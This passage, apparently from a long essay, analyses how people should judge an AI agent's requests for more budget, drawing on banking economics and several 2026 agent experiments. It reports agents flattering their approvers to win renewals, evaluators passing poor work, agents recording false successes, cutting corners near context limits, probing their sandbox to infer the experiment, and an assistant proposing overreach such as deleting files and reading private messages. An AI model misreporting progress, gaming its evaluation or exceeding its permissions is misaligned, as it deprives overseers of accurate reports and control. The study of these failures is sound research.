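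Suppose Π is between 1 and 2. A poor project is then not worth starting, because it costs two units in total, but it is worth finishing once the bank has spent the first unit. If the bank stops at that point it loses 1, and if it continues it loses only 2 − Π. The entrepreneurs know from the start whether their projects are good or poor. Those with poor projects gain if they finish and lose if the bank cuts them off, so a believable threat to cut them off would keep them from applying. The bank cannot make the threat believable, because both sides would rather continue once the first unit is spent.

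Each episode costs the maintainer $100, and the finished work is worth $150 to her. She gains $50 if the job takes one episode but loses $50 if it takes two, in which case she should never have started it. After the first night, though, she can't recover the $100 she has spent. Another $100 will buy work worth $150, so she is right to renew.

It might seem that she should have a firm policy of never paying for a second night. Whether this helps depends on how the agent responds. Suppose the agent's list contains ten jobs, of which eight take one night and two take two, and nobody can tell them apart in advance:

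- If she always pays for the second night, she gains $50 on each of eight jobs and loses $50 on each of two, for a total gain of $300.
- If she always refuses and the list stays the same, she loses $100 on each of the two slow jobs, and her total gain falls to $200.
- If the agent can tell which jobs are slow, and her policy leads it to leave them off the list, she gains $400.

Refusing to renew is worthwhile only if it changes what the agent proposes. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model it does, because entrepreneurs with poor projects don't apply if they expect to be cut off. A language model loses no money when the approver cuts it off, and it may not know which jobs are slow, so the prospect of refusal may not change what it proposes.

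Dewatripont and Maskin make refusal believable by dividing the capital between two banks, so that the bank that made the first loan has to find another lender for the second. The new lender takes a share of the return and cannot observe how well the first bank supervised the project. The first bank therefore has less reason to supervise, which makes a poor project worth less. If the project's expected return falls below 1, refinancing no longer pays and poor entrepreneurs stop applying. However, banks may also turn away slow projects that would have been highly profitable.

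The maintainer could require that a second $100 for any job come from a colleague's budget, or set a cumulative cap that she cannot lift herself, because lifting it would look like a good deal the morning after the first night. Either rule would make her refusals more believable, though for simpler reasons than in the model.

The loss in this example is only $50 because the second night finishes the job. Suppose instead that each summary includes a forecast that one more night will be enough, but the job isn't finished until the sixth night. Every morning the maintainer compares the $100 cost of another night with the $150 value of the finished job and approves. After five renewals she has spent $600 on something worth $150, a loss of $450, even though every renewal looked sensible when she granted it.

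Her calculation is right each time, but it assumes that the forecast is reliable. If every night has the same chance of finishing the job, another $100 is worth spending only when that chance is above two-thirds, since $100 is two-thirds of $150. Suppose she starts out 90% confident that the agent's forecasts are right nine times in ten, and thinks there is a 10% chance that they are right only one time in ten. After one wrong forecast, the two possibilities are equally likely, so the next forecast has only a 50% chance of being right and she should stop.

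An approver who keeps a record of past forecasts can therefore escape the trap quickly, while one who judges each forecast on its own may never escape it. The summaries make it easy to judge forecasts in isolation, because there is usually a good explanation for why last night was exceptional. The experiments on agents' estimates of their own needs bear on how optimistic these forecasts are.

### When past spending counts as a reason

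The $150 trap is easy to confuse with the sunk-cost error, which is treating money already spent as a reason to spend more. The maintainer ignored what she had spent. On the sixth morning she would have renewed even if a sponsor had paid for all the earlier nights, because paying $100 for a result worth $150 still looked like a good deal. An approver making the sunk-cost error might renew even when the finished work is worth only $50, to avoid feeling that the earlier money was wasted. If a sponsor had paid for the earlier nights, that approver would probably let the project go.

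*The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, published by the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer in 1985, reports the best-known experiments on the error. People were asked to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent most of a $10 million research budget on a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor brought out a plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 people, 41 (85%) said they would spend the remaining money to finish the project. Another group read that an employee had suggested spending the company's last $1 million of research funds on such a plane, with the competitor's plane already on the market. Of these 60 people, 10 (17%) agreed.

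The two groups faced slightly different choices, because $1 million completes the plane in one story and only starts work on it in the other. Some people who wanted to finish may have reasoned, as the maintainer did, that a small further payment would buy a finished product. The same problem affects any study of real renewals, because chains that have already cost a lot are often closer to completion.

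Language models can make this error too. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier research in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned past spending, even though stopping had the higher expected value. A maintainer who has a second model approve renewals for her would not necessarily avoid the problem.

The two problems also need different remedies. Handing the decision to someone who did not pay for the earlier nights should reduce the sunk-cost error, but it would not remove the $150 trap. The newcomer would see the same forecast and the same bargain, and might be easier to convince because they had not seen the earlier forecasts fail.

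### Paying in stages

Renewal can still be a reasonable arrangement. Venture capitalists commonly fund young companies in stages so that they can abandon one that disappoints.

Suppose the maintainer is considering a new design for the core of her program, which will take two nights at $100 each. There is an even chance that the design is sound. The result is worth $400 if it is and nothing if it isn't. If she pays for both nights in advance, she spends $200 for an expected return of $200, so on average she breaks even. If she pays for one night and finds out whether the design is sound before paying for the next, she loses $100 half the time and gains $200 the other half, for an average gain of $50. The option to abandon is worth $50 because it gives her an even chance of saving $100.

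The option is worth that much only if she can tell a bad first night from a good one. If the agent makes half of the bad nights look good, the gain falls to $25. If it makes all of them look good, she always pays for both nights and is back to breaking even.

*Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) shows how paying in stages encourages this kind of deception. In its model, an entrepreneur who knows that the investor may walk away has an incentive to make short-term results look better than they are. In an earlier version of the paper, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), the entrepreneur always manipulates the results if the investor holds an ordinary mix of debt and shares. This is a theoretical result, not a survey of real companies, but it exposes a weakness in the veto view, because the maintainer's power to refuse gives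 an agent that benefits from renewal a reason to mislead her.

Cornelli and Yosha's solution is a security that the investor can convert into a large share of the company. Flattering results make the investor less likely to leave but more likely to convert, and the entrepreneur loses much of the ownership if the investor converts. With the right terms, the entrepreneur is better off reporting honestly.

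An agent owns no shares, but the maintainer could penalize optimism in another way. Whenever a summary forecasts that one more night will finish the job, she could make that night the last. An agent that exaggerated its progress to win one more night would then lose any later nights it might have had. The rule would not affect an agent like BoMAI, which gains nothing from later nights and flatters her only because her reaction to the summary sets its score. To change that agent's reports, she would have to base the score on something it cannot write itself, such as tests she runs on the code.

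## Experiments with agents restarted many times

An agent wastes the money it spends preparing for later nights unless later episodes use what it leaves behind. The most direct test of whether they do is *Is this machine playing?* (2026), in which Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT put thirteen AI agents on a simulated island for thirty hours each, erased each agent's conversation every hour, and let it keep only its own files.

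### Thirty hours on an island

Each agent had its own copy of the island, with platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The highest point was a column called the Spire. Each agent received a text listing the position and shape of every object, and could move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. It had no task or score. The agents used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with the model Claude Opus 4.7.

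The harness did the following:

- It opened every session with the word "Begin".
- Whenever the agent ended its turn, the harness sent an automatic message asking it not to stop and to continue doing whatever it wanted.
- Five minutes before the end of each hour, it told the agent to update its memory files.
- On the hour, it closed the session, which cleared the conversation, and put every object on the island back in its original place.
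- It then started a new session with the agent's files intact. The model received the full text of a file of knowledge and techniques, and one-line summaries from a diary of past events. It could look up the full diary and reuse any programs it had written.

Each run was therefore a chain of thirty one-hour episodes, with 29 automatic renewals and a cumulative cap of thirty hours.

Cloos and colleagues introduced the hourly reset to keep the agents active, even though it looks like a restriction. They had tried *compaction*, in which the software summarises a conversation that has grown too long so that the same session can continue, but after a few hours the agents did less and often fell into idling loops. Restarting them every hour helped.

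Putting the objects back made this a strict test of carried state. Everything an agent built on the island disappeared within the hour, unlike the maintainer's altered code, so only the agent's files could connect one session to the next.

### Projects that outlasted the hour

Agent 12 drew a different figure on the ground with the cubes in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions. At the start of each session, it checked a list of what it had already built and chose a shape that was missing. The series included a spiral, an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat, which it described as "a nautical companion to the anchor". The list and the habit of checking it were enough to continue the series, so no session needed a plan for all of it.

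Agent 1 investigated a physics question across several resets. In its sixth hour it threw a cube while jumping, and the cube reached a height of 32, about six units higher than the agent had predicted. It guessed that a thrown object picks up some of the thrower's speed. If so, a throw made while falling should reach a lower height than one made standing still, and it did, reaching 16 instead of 20. The agent wrote the rule down. In the next session it varied the timing of the throw, and after another reset it rebuilt a raised platform to test whether the effect added to the launch height. It predicted a peak of about 54 and measured 62. Six of the thirteen agents discovered this effect, which the researchers had not known their simulator allowed.

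The same agent also planned for a reset. Near the end of its twenty-second hour, it noticed 25 blocks scattered across a plain from earlier throws of the rock. It noted that they would be gone in the next session, planned a last walk among them, threw one into the sky and wrote a goodbye to the island until next time. Cloos and colleagues report no attempt to save the blocks or delay the reset.

Most activities were shorter than this. Cloos and colleagues had a language model catalogue the playful activities in these thirteen runs and in ten others that used different models. It found 682, of which 520 fell within a single hour and 162 extended over several hours, including one that extended over 29. They instructed the model to merge separate events that clearly belonged to the same activity, so the count of 162 depends on how readily it merged them.

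Files can also carry mistakes forward. At the start of its twenty-second hour, Agent 10's notes listed juggling two blocks as an unsolved challenge. The agent wrote a program that reported ten successful cycles out of ten, recorded this in its diary and built a monument to it. It then tried fifty cycles, which the program reported completing in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so the agent realised that the program had been grabbing each block again just after letting go. It corrected its notes and managed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. If the reset had come before the longer attempt, the next session would have inherited a false success that the agent believed and had labelled as reliable.

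### What thirty hours of notes were worth

Cloos and colleagues then tested whether the notes made the agents more capable. They compared the thirteen experienced agents with thirteen otherwise identical ones whose memory files contained only the original templates. Each agent had one hour on a fresh island for each of four goals.

| Goal | After 30 hours | With no experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
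| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest single column | similar scores, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | similar scores, with every column above 4 blocks |

The two groups used the same model weights, so any systematic difference must come from the files. The experienced agents did better than the beginners on three goals. On the tallest-column goal they did no better, and two of them did worse than every beginner. The files may not have helped there because an agent can learn what it needs for that goal within the hour.

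To find out which notes mattered, the researchers erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files and compared the edited agent with the intact one over five one-hour runs on each goal. Agent 2 had learned that throwing the rock hard enough creates new blocks. Without that knowledge, it built an average of two towers instead of six, and two is the most it could build with the original twelve blocks. Its scores on the other three goals did not change.

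After Agent 1 lost its notes on how to throw while jumping, the time it needed to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But it put more objects on the Spire than before, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

Removing a note could also help. Agent 7's files contained a false note that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that the agent should throw them into position instead. After the researchers deleted the note, the agent built significantly taller columns.

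Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised its later sessions not to waste time on it. The other twelve agents learned to climb by jumping, but Agent 12 never got onto a raised platform, either in its thirty hours or in the tests afterwards. This may be partly why it spent so much time drawing on the ground. If so, one wrong sentence influenced the whole chain, and restarting the agent could not correct the error because it read the sentence again in every new session.

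The edits are strong evidence of causation, since nothing else differed between the two versions of an agent. But the researchers selected the three agents tested, and the five runs repeated the test on the same files, so the results cannot show how often a single note has an effect this large.

### What kept the agents going

The edits and the agents' long projects show that files carried from one bounded episode to the next are enough to link the episodes into one developing course of activity. They are much weaker evidence that an agent will try to prolong its own chain, because nobody on the island decided whether to renew. The next hour began whatever the agent had done, so how favorably it reported on its work could not affect how much time it got.

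The pressure to continue also came largely from the harness. Some agents responded to the automatic message with a single dot and took no action. After building a spiral galaxy out of blocks, agent 9 wrote that it was resting on its edge, then answered prompt after prompt with a single dot. The session would have ended there if the harness had ended it when the agent ended its turn.

The instructions also encouraged activity. One file described the agent as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The personality file therefore probably doesn't explain the variety, but these agents still received the automatic messages. They also had the same memory templates, which included instructions to write for a future self who would arrive with no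 context, so the habit of leaving useful notes came partly from the researchers.

The choice of model made a large difference. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did a much narrower range of things, even though they had the full instructions, including the personality file. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. Restarting a model every hour evidently does not produce a rich series of projects by itself.

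Forcing an agent to continue can still be useful. In the tower test, one of the inexperienced agents built two towers, worked out that twelve blocks were not enough for a third, and said it had met the goal. It then kept exploring, presumably because the harness kept prompting it, discovered that the rock makes new blocks, and built three more towers. Its first report was honest, but an approver who relied on it would have had no reason to approve more work.

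The island was also harmless by design. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment connected only to its own island. In early runs without sandboxes, agents read the source code that defined their world, or found parallel runs and interacted with them. Some inferred that they were part of an experiment and wrote notes about what it was testing. An agent doing software maintenance usually needs wider access than a sandbox like this allows, and its notes could preserve whatever it learned from that access as easily as they could preserve a way of throwing blocks.

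### Anthropic's harnesses for software projects

Anthropic has built similar chains for work with a definite purpose. Its November 2025 post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares such a project to one staffed by engineers who work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic's engineers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the company's chat website and found that running the model in a loop with compaction was not enough.

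The agent failed in two ways. It often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished and undocumented. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spend much of its time repairing the program. Later in a project, it sometimes started a new session, saw that much of the program already worked, and declared the project finished.

To address this, the engineers gave the first session a different instruction. In that session, an "initializer" agent sets up a progress file, a script for starting the program, a history of changes to the code and a detailed list of features. For the chat website, it listed more than 200 features, each with steps for checking it and initially marked as failing. Every later session reads these records, works on a feature, updates the progress file and leaves the code in good order. The engineers stored the feature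 list in JSON, a structured data format, because, according to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), their models were less likely to overwrite it.

Anthropic's coding agents work through a feature list that the first session wrote. Once every feature passes, the task gives no reason for another renewal, whereas the maintainer's chain has no such endpoint. This comes close to Drexler's bounded service, provided that nobody extends the list. However, an agent expanded a short request into the list of 200 features, so a person who approves the request has not necessarily approved the scope.

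These harnesses also make preparing for later sessions part of the job. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which documents a feature that lets Claude keep files between conversations, includes a standing instruction to assume that an interruption could come at any moment and that unrecorded progress may be lost. An agent that follows it will use part of every budget to prepare for the next session. An approver therefore cannot treat careful notes for later sessions as a sign that the agent has acquired long-term goals of its own, because good handoffs and long-term plans may look much the same in the files.

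A later design from Anthropic divides the work among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator builds the program, and an evaluator tests it by clicking through it as a user would. In the first version, the generator built one feature at a time. Before each stretch of work, the generator and evaluator agreed on what would count as done. The work failed if it fell below a fixed threshold on any criterion.

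The evaluator's role is much like the approver's. Anthropic made it separate because agents asked to judge their own work tended to praise it even when it was plainly mediocre. Early versions of the evaluator were also lenient, finding real faults but dismissing them as unimportant and approving the work. The evaluator graded reasonably only after several rounds of comparing its judgments with a person's and rewriting its instructions. It was then useful. In one run, which took about four hours and cost $124, it reported that the record button in a music program switched on and off without capturing any sound. These are an engineer's accounts of a few projects, not controlled experiments, but they suggest that a maintainer who lets a second model decide on renewals should first check that it can refuse them.

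### Wrapping up early

In 2025 the AI company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortune (2025) reported that as the model neared the end of its context window, it began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it estimated that it was running out of room, a tendency that Cognition called "context anxiety". According to *The model that learned to worry* (fischerafael), the model's estimates of how many tokens it had left were precise but consistently too low.

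Anthropic saw the same behaviour and found that compaction did not stop it, because the model was still continuing a long session. Its engineers instead cleared the whole context and started a new agent with a written handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps. These resets became essential to the harness for Sonnet 4.5, but they used extra tokens and added delay and complexity.

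The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, so the engineers dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". The island agents used a later Opus model but still needed hourly resets to stay active, possibly because they ran for a day or more with nothing in particular to finish, while Anthropic's agents ran for hours and had a specification to complete.

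Stopping early remains a practical concern with newer models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, in a version covering models released in 2026, includes "early stopping in long agent prompts" as a topic for Claude Haiku 5.5 and "finishing long tasks" as one for Claude Fable 5.1.

*Scaling Managed Agents* also describes a way to make interruptions matter less. Anthropic's hosted service keeps a permanent log, outside the harness, of everything that happens in a session. If the harness crashes, a new one can fetch the log and resume from the last event. The log preserves far more than a page of notes, and brings a chain closer to an exact save and restore, where stopping and restarting the agent changes nothing. It is meant for recovering from failures, but it would also let an approver restart an agent weeks after refusing it more money.

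Developers have good reason to treat early wrapping-up as a defect when the limit is only technical, since a full context window doesn't mean that anybody wants the work to end. In a 2025 guide, Anthropic offered a sample prompt with a notice that the software would compact the context automatically and an instruction not to stop early over the "token budget", even near its end. The prompt did not distinguish between kinds of limit. The maintainer's $100 is also a token budget, but she chose the figure because she wanted the agent to stop there. An agent that has learned to expect more room whenever it runs out might start a large change with $5 left. None of these experiments tested whether models respond differently to a limit that somebody chose and one that the software will lift automatically.

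## Experiments on whether agents know how much more they need

When the maintainer's agent runs out of money and asks for another $100, it is forecasting, explicitly or not, that another night will produce something worth paying for. In the $150 refinancing example, the maintainer lost money because these forecasts were repeatedly wrong. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how accurate agents' forecasts are. Most of the tasks had a clear end, and the agents gained nothing by asking for more.

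### Estimates in the middle of a run

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether a model that is partway through a task can tell how much more it needs. Their method separates doing the work from estimating its cost:

1. An agent attempts the task with no budget in force, while software records every turn and what it cost.
2. The software shows the same model the record up to the end of the first turn, with a summary of the resources used so far. It asks how much more the task will take, and whether the agent can finish within a stated limit.
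3. The model answers with a range, such as 800 to 1,200 tokens, or with the word "impossible".
4. The software repeats the question for later turns, then compares each answer with what the run went on to use and whether it succeeded.

Asking for the estimate during a replay keeps the resources used for estimating separate from those used for the task. The model is shown nothing from later turns, so its estimate relies only on information available at that point.

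The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the lowest and highest result among the five models.

| Environment | Work | Resources to estimate | Ranges that contained the true figure | Tokens saved on failed runs by stopping at "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets in a small grid | Tokens | 9–46% | 11–48% |
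| Search-R1 | Answer questions that take several searches | Tokens | 0–37% | 0–19% |
| SWE-bench | Fix reported problems in real software | Tokens | 7–44% | 7–51% |
| Warehouse | Manage stock and cash for a simulated manufacturer | Money, time and storage space | 17–50% | 42–91% |

Even on successful runs, the predicted ranges contained the true figure at most half the time. In all twenty combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. Within an environment, the models that were worse at the task were more optimistic about it. But better performance did not guarantee better forecasts. On Search-R1, Opus answered the most questions correctly, but Sonnet's ranges contained the true figure more often.

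An approver most needs a warning when a run is going to fail. On failing runs, more than 70% of the models' verdicts were still "feasible" after they had used 60% of the budget, and the share dropped sharply only in the final fifth. Suppose that at the 60% point the maintainer gives a job a 50% chance of success, and the agent then tells her it is feasible. Even if agents always say this about jobs that will succeed, they also say it about at least 70% of jobs that will fail, so her estimate should rise to no more than 59%.

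A verdict of "impossible" is more useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that having software end each run at the first such verdict would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings look especially large because of Warehouse, where the researchers deliberately put half the targets out of reach.

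The coding tasks are closer to the maintainer's work. No coding run that received an "impossible" verdict later succeeded, but only 44 of the 125 failed runs received one at any turn the researchers sampled. The maintainer could reasonably stop paying when her agent reports that a job is hopeless, but she can't take the absence of such a report as a good sign.

Training can improve the warnings. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on Sokoban examples, and its accuracy at telling feasible positions from impossible ones rose from 25.5% to about 90%. The ranges it predicted improved less, and after further training they still contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Models trained on one environment and tested on another kept at most 36% of their score, so a developer would probably have to train an agent to forecast on the kind of work it will do.

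### Forecasts before the work starts

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to predict their own token use at the start of coding tasks. They found the same optimism, with every model tending to guess too low. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

Token use is hard to predict partly because it varies between runs of the same task. When the same model attempted the same problem four times, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. The maintainer's own sense of difficulty would not help much. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour.

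Agents also overrate their chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time.

The error goes the other way when agents estimate time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, asked three agents how many minutes each task would take, and then timed the agents on the same tasks with no limit. In a separate experiment, they told the agents to work on each task for the whole of a stated period, and tried three periods per task.

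| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median time taken | 13 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

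Bai and colleagues also asked before the work began, so the timing of the question cannot explain why token forecasts are too low and time forecasts too high. The two experiments used different models, which may partly explain the difference. Models may also learn about durations from people's accounts of their own work, which rarely mention tokens, and then allow too little for their own speed. The maintainer has no general correction to apply, because doubling an agent's token estimate might be prudent but doubling its time estimate would usually make it worse.

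The second experiment suggests that an agent that uses all its allotted time may not have needed it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra finished a practical task on time. In 11 runs, it was still changing the result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24 it was checking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a command that only waited.

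More time often made no difference. The longest period for each task was typically 16 times the shortest, but it produced the same score on nearly two-thirds of tasks and a higher one on only about a quarter. Some improvements were large, however. On one computer-use task, Fable stopped with a score of 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and reached 100% when asked to work for an hour. An approver who refused every extension would miss improvements like this.

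Some training methods encourage agents to use everything they get. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, found that existing models adapted poorly to time limits, and trained a model to do better. It earned nothing if it ran over. If it succeeded in time, it earned a bonus proportional to

sin(π*t* / 2*T*)

where *t* is the time used and *T* the limit. Using half the time earned 71% of the bonus, and using all of it earned the full amount. This makes sense if more work usually improves the answer. But an agent that learned to fill its time would reach the end of every budget, and the fact that it had run out would tell the maintainer nothing about how much work was left.

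### Whether it helps to tell the agent its budget

If agents forecast badly because they lose track of the budget, reminding them of it might help. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* with 5,835 runs of two small open-weight models. In the main part, one model tried to repair 136 short Python functions, with four runs per function under each condition. After each attempt, it received the number of hidden tests its repair had passed, and it could try again while it had tokens left. The token cap allowed about two attempts.

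Nabi and colleagues varied the cap and the instructions separately. The instructions included either no extra sentence, a sentence stating the budget, or a placebo sentence of similar length saying only that the task belonged to a batch of automated evaluations. The table gives the share of runs that solved the task.

| | No extra sentence | Placebo sentence | Budget sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap in force | 73.5% | not tested | 76.5% |
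| Cap in force | 53.5% | 60.7% | 57.9% |

Enforcing the cap without mentioning it reduced the share of solved tasks by 20 percentage points. Stating the budget seems to recover 4.4 of those points, but the placebo sentence recovered 7.2. The budget sentence thus did 2.8 points worse than the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 points better. A countdown after each attempt did no better than a neutral message in the same place. Nabi and colleagues tried only one placebo sentence and do not know why it helped.

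In the same experiment, removing the cap added about 9,500 tokens to the average run and raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, so each additional solved task took roughly 47,000 extra tokens. Runs under the silent cap used 1,179 tokens per solved task. A quarter of the uncapped runs continued until they hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and these probably account for most of the extra tokens. Small increases in the cap produced more successes per extra token. In a test on 18 other tasks, caps of about one, two and four attempts led to success rates of 63%, 71% and 82%. This suggests that an approver should be more willing to grant the first renewal than the tenth, at least for jobs of this kind.

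In an earlier experiment, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that budget information helps web-search agents. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, they gave agents a tracker that showed, after every search or page visit, how many of each they had used and how many remained. With limits of 100 searches and 100 page visits, the tracker raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points across three models and three sets of questions. On the hardest set, Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well with the tracker and limits of 10 as it did with no tracker and limits of 100, at 31% lower cost.

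The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement:

- An agent can count searches, but it has no easy way to count tokens or to know how many its next attempt will use.
- The search agents often stopped with most of their allowance unused. With a limit of 100, Gemini made only about 14 searches per question, so a reminder that more were available could change what it did. The repair agents had room for about two attempts and could do little with the information.
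- The tracker came with advice on how to search at different budget levels, and told the agent to make the best use of what remained. The main budget sentence in the repair experiment gave only the number.
- Liu and colleagues had no placebo, so some of their gain could come from adding any text at all.

The placebo result is the better evidence about the effect of stating a number, but it comes from small models on short repairs. Nabi and colleagues acknowledge that larger models working on whole programs might respond differently. For the maintainer, giving the agent a countable allowance with advice on how to use it seems more promising than writing "you have $100" in the instructions.

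### Agents that stop with money left

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) saw agents do the opposite of repeatedly asking for more. For the CRUX project, they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate computing allowance, and instructions to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

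Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and were encouraged to spend the money. They had good reason to continue. The harness let them ask a separate copy of the model to review each draft, and in about fifteen rounds the reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One agent tried and rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that the method it had been looking for did not exist, and it never changed course.

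This trial included a real renewal, though of time and not money. The original deadline was five days. The agents submitted drafts with their own verdict of "Weak Reject" and a list of what they would do with more time, which is close to what the maintainer reads each morning. Kirgis and colleagues gave them another 24 hours. One agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed. The other revised its paper and received another "Weak Reject" from its own reviewer. The listed next steps were plausible, but the papers needed a different approach, and neither list led to one.

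Kirgis and colleagues then gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, nearly 100 hours before its time limit. Most of the money went to testing hypotheses, and only a few hundred dollars remained when it started writing the paper. The harness restarted this agent whenever it stopped with budget remaining, so the run cannot show whether the model would have stopped early on its own.

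In other evaluations, people prompt the agent to keep working. Kirgis and colleagues cite a note on the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train small language models. According to the note, someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. As in the island experiment, the agent's apparent persistence came partly from outside the agent.

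The CRUX trials covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind. But the unspent money is documented, and it suggests that overspending and stopping early may both happen because the agent cannot tell whether more work along the same lines will help. If so, an agent's claim that it has finished deserves as much checking as a claim that it needs a little more.

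### Better evidence than the agent's word

When an agent says "I need a little more," the maintainer can infer that it has not given up on the job. The request is only weak evidence that the job will succeed, and if the agent gives the amount in tokens, the figure is probably too low. The models in *BAGEN* made these errors even though they had nothing to gain from a hopeful answer. An agent whose developers had rewarded it for winning renewals might make larger errors.

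The harness can supply some better evidence without asking the agent. Bai and colleagues found that when a model attempted the same problem several times, the more expensive runs were not reliably more accurate, and they included many more repeated views and edits of the same files. Some rework is useful, but if an agent spends most of a night on files it has already edited several times, that is a reason to look more closely. The harness should also keep the record of time and money spent. In *AgentTime*, agents estimated the length of a finished run quite accurately when their transcripts contained timestamps. Without timestamps, their estimates were typically off by a factor of about 2.6 to more than 5.

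Simple arithmetic can be a useful check on a forecast. In the Warehouse environment, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a rule that assumed each future turn would use as much as the average past turn. The models usually predicted storage use better than the rule did, but the rule often predicted money use about as well. If the maintainer's agent has fixed four of ten bugs for $100, the same rule predicts that the other six will cost $150. That estimate will be too low if the agent fixed the easy bugs first.

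A separate monitor can estimate an agent's chance of success. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a language model trained on a coding agent's past runs to predict partway through a new run whether it will fail. The operator chooses what share of successful runs the monitor may stop by mistake. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that the system reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% with that share set at 5%. *EarlyEval* (2026) uses two predictors, one for success and one for failure, and ends the run when either predictor's confidence is high enough. *StopLoss* (2026) also stops an agent when it predicts failure, before the budget runs out.

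*Disentangling Task Difficulty* also raises a problem with how researchers evaluate such monitors. A monitor can score well by recognising hard tasks, even if it cannot tell a good run from a bad one on the same task. Such a monitor would help the maintainer decide whether a job is worth funding, but not whether to pay for another night on the existing work or discard it and start again.

If she has no trained monitor, she can ask a model to look for faults. Kaddour and colleagues got the most realistic estimates of success when they told the model to search for bugs. This supports the earlier idea of spending $5 on a separate run that criticises the summary. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that a cheap preliminary probe can predict the full cost of a new task.

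All of these methods need a job that can end, so they are of little use for "improve the program". For a job such as fixing the six remaining bugs, the maintainer can also compare the agent's forecast with the final bill. After a few such jobs, she would know how far to trust her own agent's forecasts, which she cannot learn from any of these experiments.

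## Experiments with people who approve repeatedly

Better forecasts help the maintainer only if she uses them when she decides. For the veto view to hold, her refusals must depend on the quality of the work. In the experiments closest to this question, people approved an agent's actions one after another rather than its budgets.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of giving permission to an AI assistant. In August 2026, 113 US residents who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of errands, which consisted of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the participant had requested, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the request. In these, the assistant proposed to call the airport, add $12 of travel insurance,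 buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, post publicly about the trip, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

All participants saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, but the three groups made decisions differently:

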